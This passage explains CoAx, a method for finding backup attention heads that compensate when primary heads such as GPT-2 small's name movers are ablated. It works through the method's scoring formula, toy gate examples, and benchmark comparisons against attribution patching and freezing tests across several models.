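5. For each head, subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the heads by the result.

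For a head u, the score is

growth(u) = E(change from removing u without S) − E(change from removing u with S present)

where E reduces a change in about 50,000 logits to a single number. If pᵢ is the intact model's probability for token i, and vᵢ is the change in that token's logit, then

E(v) = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², with v̄ = Σ pᵢvᵢ

averaged over the prompts. This is the variance of the logit changes, with likely tokens counting for more. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%, and removing a head lowers only Mary's logit, by 1. Then v̄ is 0.9 and E is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. If both logits fell by 1, E would be 0, which is right because the probabilities wouldn't change. For small changes, E is about twice the KL divergence from the intact output.

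Each candidate head needs two runs of its own, and all the candidates share the runs in steps 1 and 3. With three name movers in S, GPT-2 small has 141 candidates, so the scan takes 284 runs over the prompts. Gong and colleagues measured 5.7 seconds for a scan of GPT-2 small and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Scan time grows in proportion to the number of candidates. A larger S does not lengthen the scan, because we remove all its heads at once.

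Growth can also separate cases with the same cross-interaction. In the three earlier examples (saturation, a dormant backup and a standing opponent), the cross-interaction between head P and the other head was +1.4. In the table, P is the known set, and the squared change in output is a simple version of E.

| Mechanism | Drop without the other head, P present | Same drop, P removed | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
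| Saturation | 0.6 | 2 | 4 − 0.36 = +3.64 |
| Dormant backup | 0 | 1.4 | 1.96 − 0 = +1.96 |
| Standing opponent | −1.4 | 0 | 0 − 1.96 = −1.96 |

Ahmad and colleagues attribute the apparent backups on the name task to opposition that was already present, but a head that merely stopped opposing the answer would get a negative growth score. Still, a positive score doesn't prove that a head supports the answer, because squaring discards the direction of the effect. A head that opposes the answer more strongly after S is removed also scores above zero.

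### Two heads that look identical in the intact model

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are impossible to detect from measurements of individual heads in the intact model. Their proof uses two candidates: b, which can replace S, and n, which does nothing. Both have an activation of 1. Let q be 1 when S is present and 0 when it is removed, and let the output be

q + (1 − q)b

| | S present | S removed |
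|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Output without b | 1 | 0 |
| Output without n | 1 | 1 |
| Slope of the output with respect to b | 0 | 1 |
| Slope of the output with respect to n | 0 | 0 |

While S is present, b and n have the same activation, the same slope and the same ablation effect. Any score computed only from those three quantities is therefore the same for both. But CoAx gives b a positive score and n a score of 0.

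When q and b can only be 0 or 1, this formula is an OR gate. The proposition therefore extends the result from the toy transformer, where single knockouts and HISP's gradients each gave both heads a score of zero. It also shows that the word "dormant" can be slightly misleading, since b is active all along but the output doesn't depend on it while S is present.

The result applies only to measurements of one head at a time in the intact model. Denoising would reveal b, since it starts with both S and b off. The result also doesn't cover scores that compare the activity of different heads.

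### What the change in effect adds up to

The second proposition says what removing S reveals. The change in a head's effect equals the sum of every interaction term that includes that head and at least one member of S. If S contains A and B, the change in the effect of u is

I(u, A) + I(u, B) + I(u, A, B)

where the first two terms are the pairwise cross-interactions and the last is the three-way term. In the earlier example of three components that each supply 0.5 towards an output capped at 1, each pair has an interaction of +0.5 and the three-way term is −0.5. Removing one component from the intact model costs nothing. Once two are gone, removing the last costs 0.5, which matches 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5. Pair tests alone would predict a cost of 1.

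CoAx measures this sum without measuring its parts, so it can't show which member of S a backup replaces, and positive and negative terms can cancel. But it takes fewer runs than adding up pairs and is more complete. In GPT-2 small, CoAx took 283 runs and a version that used only pairwise terms took 567, not counting the shared run of the intact model. CoAx also recovered the known backups slightly better.

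Removing a component first also works on the nested gates where noising and denoising failed. In (A1 OR A2) AND (A3 OR A4), if S is A1, removing A2 turns the output off, while removing A3 or A4 alone still does nothing. A2 is the only input that can replace A1 and the only one whose effect grows. In (A1 AND A2) OR (A3 AND A4), removing A1 disables the first pathway and makes both A3 and A4 necessary, so CoAx finds both components of the backup pathway.

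### Joint and separate damage in GPT-2 small

Gong and colleagues tested CoAx on 96 name-task prompts from a single template, using zero ablation. Removing the three name movers lowered the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. They then compared joint knockouts with the sums of the separate effects:

| Heads removed | Sum of separate drops | Joint drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
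| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

Neither group shows redundancy when tested alone. Ablating the backups does 0.30 of damage when the name movers are present. Ablating both groups does 1.30 and ablating only the name movers does 0.28, so the backups account for 1.02 when the name movers are absent. The cross-interaction between the two groups is therefore +0.72. The effects of ablating a random set of 11 heads were approximately additive.

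This extends a finding by Wang and colleagues to the full model. When they removed heads from their circuit one after another, the backups supplied part of the answer once the name movers were gone. The measurements are in logits, so a conversion to probabilities can't explain the excess. But the 11 heads aren't the only route to the answer, because without them about half the original logit difference remained and the model still preferred the right name on 71% of prompts.

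Heads other than the backups also compensated for the removal. The three name movers had been adding 2.52 directly to the logit difference. After they were removed, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose by 1.16, from −0.77 to +0.39. Those heads include the two negative name movers, so part of their increase probably comes from weaker copy suppression.

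### How well the ranking finds the backups

Gong and colleagues score each ranking by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. CoAx scored 0.941. Eight backups and 133 other heads make 1,064 pairs, so CoAx ordered about 1,000 of them correctly.

They compared it with attribution patching (AtP), a gradient-based score like HISP, and with AtP* GradDrop, a refined version that repeats the estimate with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time. They computed each measure in the intact model and after removing the name movers, and also tried the difference between the two.

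| Measure of a head's effect | Intact model | Name movers removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtP | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| AtP* GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |
| Ablation, measured by E | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |

Subtracting the intact effect greatly improves every measure, so most of CoAx's advantage comes from comparing the two states. If effects are measured only after the name movers are removed, heads that were important all along also rank highly. The choice of E matters less, since a plain sum of squared logit changes still scored 0.905.

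AtP* has the best intact-model score in the main comparison, 0.665. Single knockouts scored higher, at 0.753, when Gong and colleagues replaced activations with their mean instead of zero. Mean ablation also raised CoAx's score, to 0.974, so the gap remains large.

ROC-AUC can make a search for eight heads among 141 look more precise than it is. Only four of CoAx's top eight heads are known backups, and six of its top 20. Average precision is a stricter measure. It is calculated by finding the share of backups among the heads ranked down to each backup, then averaging those shares. CoAx scored 0.557, compared with 0.098 for AtP*.

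Some of the other highly ranked heads may be real backups that Wang and colleagues didn't list. Gong and colleagues built a second list without removing any heads. They selected heads that attend to the right name and copy it, then counted the three largest contributors as primaries and five weak contributors as backups. The primaries were the same three name movers, and the backups were three of the eight known ones plus heads 11.1 and 11.6. Head 11.6 also appears as a backup in the dose experiments. On the second list, CoAx scored 0.983 and single knockouts scored 0.444.

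The original list may also contain heads that don't belong on it, such as the three that barely responded when Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers. If so, a perfect measure of growth would not rank all eight at the top, and a ROC-AUC of 1 would be a sign that the score measures something else.

Scores built for this task or tuned differently can do better than CoAx on the original list. The change in each head's direct contribution to the logit difference after the name movers are removed reaches 0.971. This score has an advantage because it is close to how Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups. It also requires knowing which two names to compare. Dividing the two values of E instead of subtracting them reaches 0.984 and puts all eight backups in the top 20. Gong and colleagues kept subtraction because their theory applies to it directly and because dividing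 by an effect close to zero is unstable. The difference between the two scores was not statistically significant.

### Whether any large ablation would do

Removing three important heads puts a model in an unusual state, where many heads might matter more just because the model is damaged. If so, CoAx would be finding fragile heads, and it wouldn't matter much which three heads were removed first.

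Gong and colleagues tested this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads. They kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage they did to the task, the size of the change they made to the output, and their depth in the network. When CoAx started from these sets, it scored an average of 0.40 at ranking the known backups on new prompts (standard deviation 0.13 across sets), which is slightly worse than guessing. When it started from the real name movers, it scored about 0.94 on the same prompts.

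Other parts of the name-task circuit didn't work as starting points either. Removing the S-inhibition heads gave 0.688, and removing the induction heads gave 0.359, even though each removal did far more damage than removing the name movers. The S-inhibition result may be above 0.5 because those heads direct the name movers, so removing them partly disables the name movers.

LayerNorm is a specific case of this concern, because its rescaling after an ablation can make every remaining head seem to gain influence. To control for this, Gong and colleagues recorded LayerNorm's scaling in the intact model and held it fixed during the ablations. The known backups kept about 81% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero. The ROC-AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983, so the rescaling had slightly obscured the backups.

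The backups also responded in proportion to the damage. When Gong and colleagues turned the name movers down in steps instead of removing them outright, the average loss from ablating a backup grew steadily:

| Name movers' output removed | Average loss from ablating a backup | Average loss from ablating a random head |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 | −0.004 |
| 25% | 0.062 | −0.009 |
| 50% | 0.076 | −0.014 |
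| 75% | 0.090 | −0.019 |
| 100% | 0.104 | −0.023 |

This is almost a straight line, which is consistent with the gradual responses in the dose experiments. The backups also support the right answer at every step, and their support increases as the name movers weaken.

### Freezing heads at their intact outputs

CoAx measures growth over the whole vocabulary, and little of that growth may concern the two names. For every known backup, less than 1% of the measured effect lay along the difference between the right and wrong names. Gong and colleagues therefore tested separately whether the selected heads repair the behaviour.

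One experiment ablated the name movers and froze eight other heads at their outputs from the intact model. The frozen heads still contribute as usual but can't respond to the ablation. Any drop in the logit difference beyond that from ablating the name movers alone measures how much of the repair came from these heads' response.

| Heads frozen | Further drop | Known backups among them |
|---|---|---|
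| Known backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| CoAx's top eight | 0.90 | 4 |
| Top eight by effect after removal only | 0.03 | 1 |
| Random | 0.27 | 0.25 on average |
| Top eight by co-activation | 1.97 | 3 |
| AtP*'s top eight | 1.36 | 0 |

CoAx's heads contribute to the repair, though the figure for random heads varied widely (standard deviation 0.37). Co-activation ranks heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers in the intact model. It reached a ROC-AUC of 0.93 without removing any heads, and freezing the heads it selected did more than twice as much damage as freezing CoAx's. Freezing AtP*'s selection also did more damage than freezing CoAx's, even though it contains none of the known backups.

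The constructed examples help explain this. Suppose P is ablated and we freeze the other head. A dormant backup stays at 0 instead of writing 1.4, and a standing opponent stays at −1.4 instead of rising to 0, so freezing lowers the output by 1.4 in both cases. Under saturation, the other head writes 2 whether or not it is frozen, so freezing it doesn't change the output. The freezing test therefore can't distinguish a backup from an opponent, and it misses a redundant head that was already fully active.

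Head 10.7 probably shows the same problem in GPT-2 small, because freezing it prevents the suppression of "Mary" from weakening. The older measure based on direct contributions often ranks this head in its top eight, and freezing those eight heads causes a drop of 1.62. Gong and colleagues therefore treat a large drop as evidence that a set is involved in the repair, but not as a measure of how well the set matches the backups.

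### Adding the heads to an incomplete circuit

If CoAx has found the missing backups, adding them to a circuit should make it respond more like the full model when the name movers are removed. Gong and colleagues tested this by removing the three name movers from both the circuit and the model, as in Wang and colleagues' completeness test, and measuring the gap between the two drops in logit difference.

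| Circuit | Gap |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.474 |
| Plus eight random heads | 0.499 |
| Plus co-activation's top eight | 0.403 |
| Plus AtP*'s top eight | 0.309 |
| Published circuit | 0.300 |
| Plus CoAx's top eight | 0.236 |
| Plus top eight by effect after removal only | 0.181 |

The paper's main text reports a larger improvement for CoAx, from 0.755 to 0.205, but the abstract and appendix agree with the figures here.

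CoAx halves the gap and leaves a smaller one than the published circuit does. The simpler score in the last row leaves an even smaller gap, although only one of its eight heads is a known backup and freezing them had almost no effect. A single gap in logit difference is easy to close with the wrong heads, because any heads that bring the circuit's drop closer to the model's will shrink it. The original completeness test partly avoids this problem by removing many different subsets.

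Gong and colleagues therefore also ran a knockout comparison. They removed the name movers together with each selection of eight heads and compared the result with removing the name movers and the known backups. With CoAx's selection removed, the logit difference was an average of 0.99 away from the target per prompt. The distance was 1.79 for co-activation, 1.71 for the simpler score, and 1.24 for random heads. CoAx tied for closest with the version that divides instead of subtracting, but its advantage over random heads is small for a method meant to identify the same pathway. It did better on the output as a whole, with a KL divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47 for random heads.

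### Other circuits and other models

Only GPT-2 small's name task has a published list of backups to check against. For other circuits, Gong and colleagues used the freezing test as the reference, freezing one head at a time to measure how much each contributed to the repair. They did this after removing each of four kinds of heads, with three prompt formats for each kind, and compared the resulting ranking with CoAx's using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

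| Heads removed first | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.204 |
| Induction | 0.193 |
| S-inhibition | 0.066 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.030 |

The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123, so a head's CoAx score is a weak predictor of how much repair it will do. Some disagreement is expected because when an opposing head weakens, the freezing test counts the change as repair, while CoAx gives the head a negative score. The correlation is weak even among the name movers, where CoAx did well at finding the listed backups.

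The last experiment covered eight models from six families, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. Gong and colleagues used attention patterns to identify each model's four strongest induction heads. They removed those four, then ten more heads chosen by the method being tested, and measured how much worse the model became at continuing repeated sequences than when the ten were random. Removing the heads chosen by CoAx hurt performance more than removing random ones in all eight models.

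Random heads are a weak control because most heads in a model have little to do with repeated sequences. The model's next ten induction heads are a better control. In the detailed results, removing the heads CoAx picked did more damage than removing these in five of the eight models, though the main text reports six. Averaged over model families, removing CoAx's picks did 6.70 times as much damage as removing random heads, but the ratio for AtP*, which picks heads without removing anything first, was 6.86. Qwen2.5-7B accounts for much of both averages, with a ratio of about 22 for each method.

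The cross-model test also gives heads a higher score when removing them does more damage to the task. The knockout comparison in GPT-2 small had shown that this measure is misleading, because removing the heads found with AtP* did much more damage than removing the known backups. Heads that were important from the start would also score well in this test, so it doesn't show that these models have backup induction heads.

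### Choosing what to remove first

The analyst has to supply S. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues had already identified the name movers, and in the other models attention patterns were enough to pick out induction heads. For an unfamiliar behaviour, the analyst may have no such guide, and single knockouts may not reveal the primary heads if redundancy hides them too.

CoAx can still find the backups when S is incomplete. It recovered the known backups with a score of 0.94 when one of the three name movers was removed, 0.97 with two removed and 0.94 with all three. Including wrong heads in S did more harm. Removing one head from outside the circuit along with the three name movers lowered the score to 0.92, and removing four such heads lowered it to 0.74.

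Someone with no hypothesis could try every head in turn as S. In GPT-2 small, that amounts to testing every pair of heads, which is feasible. But it also brings back the blind spot of pair tests. Take an OR gate with inputs A, B and C, all on:

| Removed first | Output | Output without B as well | Output without C as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | – | 0 |

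With A removed, either B or C alone keeps the gate on, so both have a growth score of 0. This is consistent with the second proposition because, with S = {A}, the change in B's effect includes only the interaction between A and B, which is 0, and not the three-way term.

Gong and colleagues describe adding newly found heads to S and repeating the scan. This can work when redundancy is partial, as with the three components that each supply 0.5, because the first scan then finds something to add. In the strict OR, the first scan gives B and C the same score as a head that does nothing, so the analyst can't tell from it what to remove next. CoAx can find C only after the analyst has removed both A and B, and it can find the last input of a ten-input OR only after the other nine are removed.
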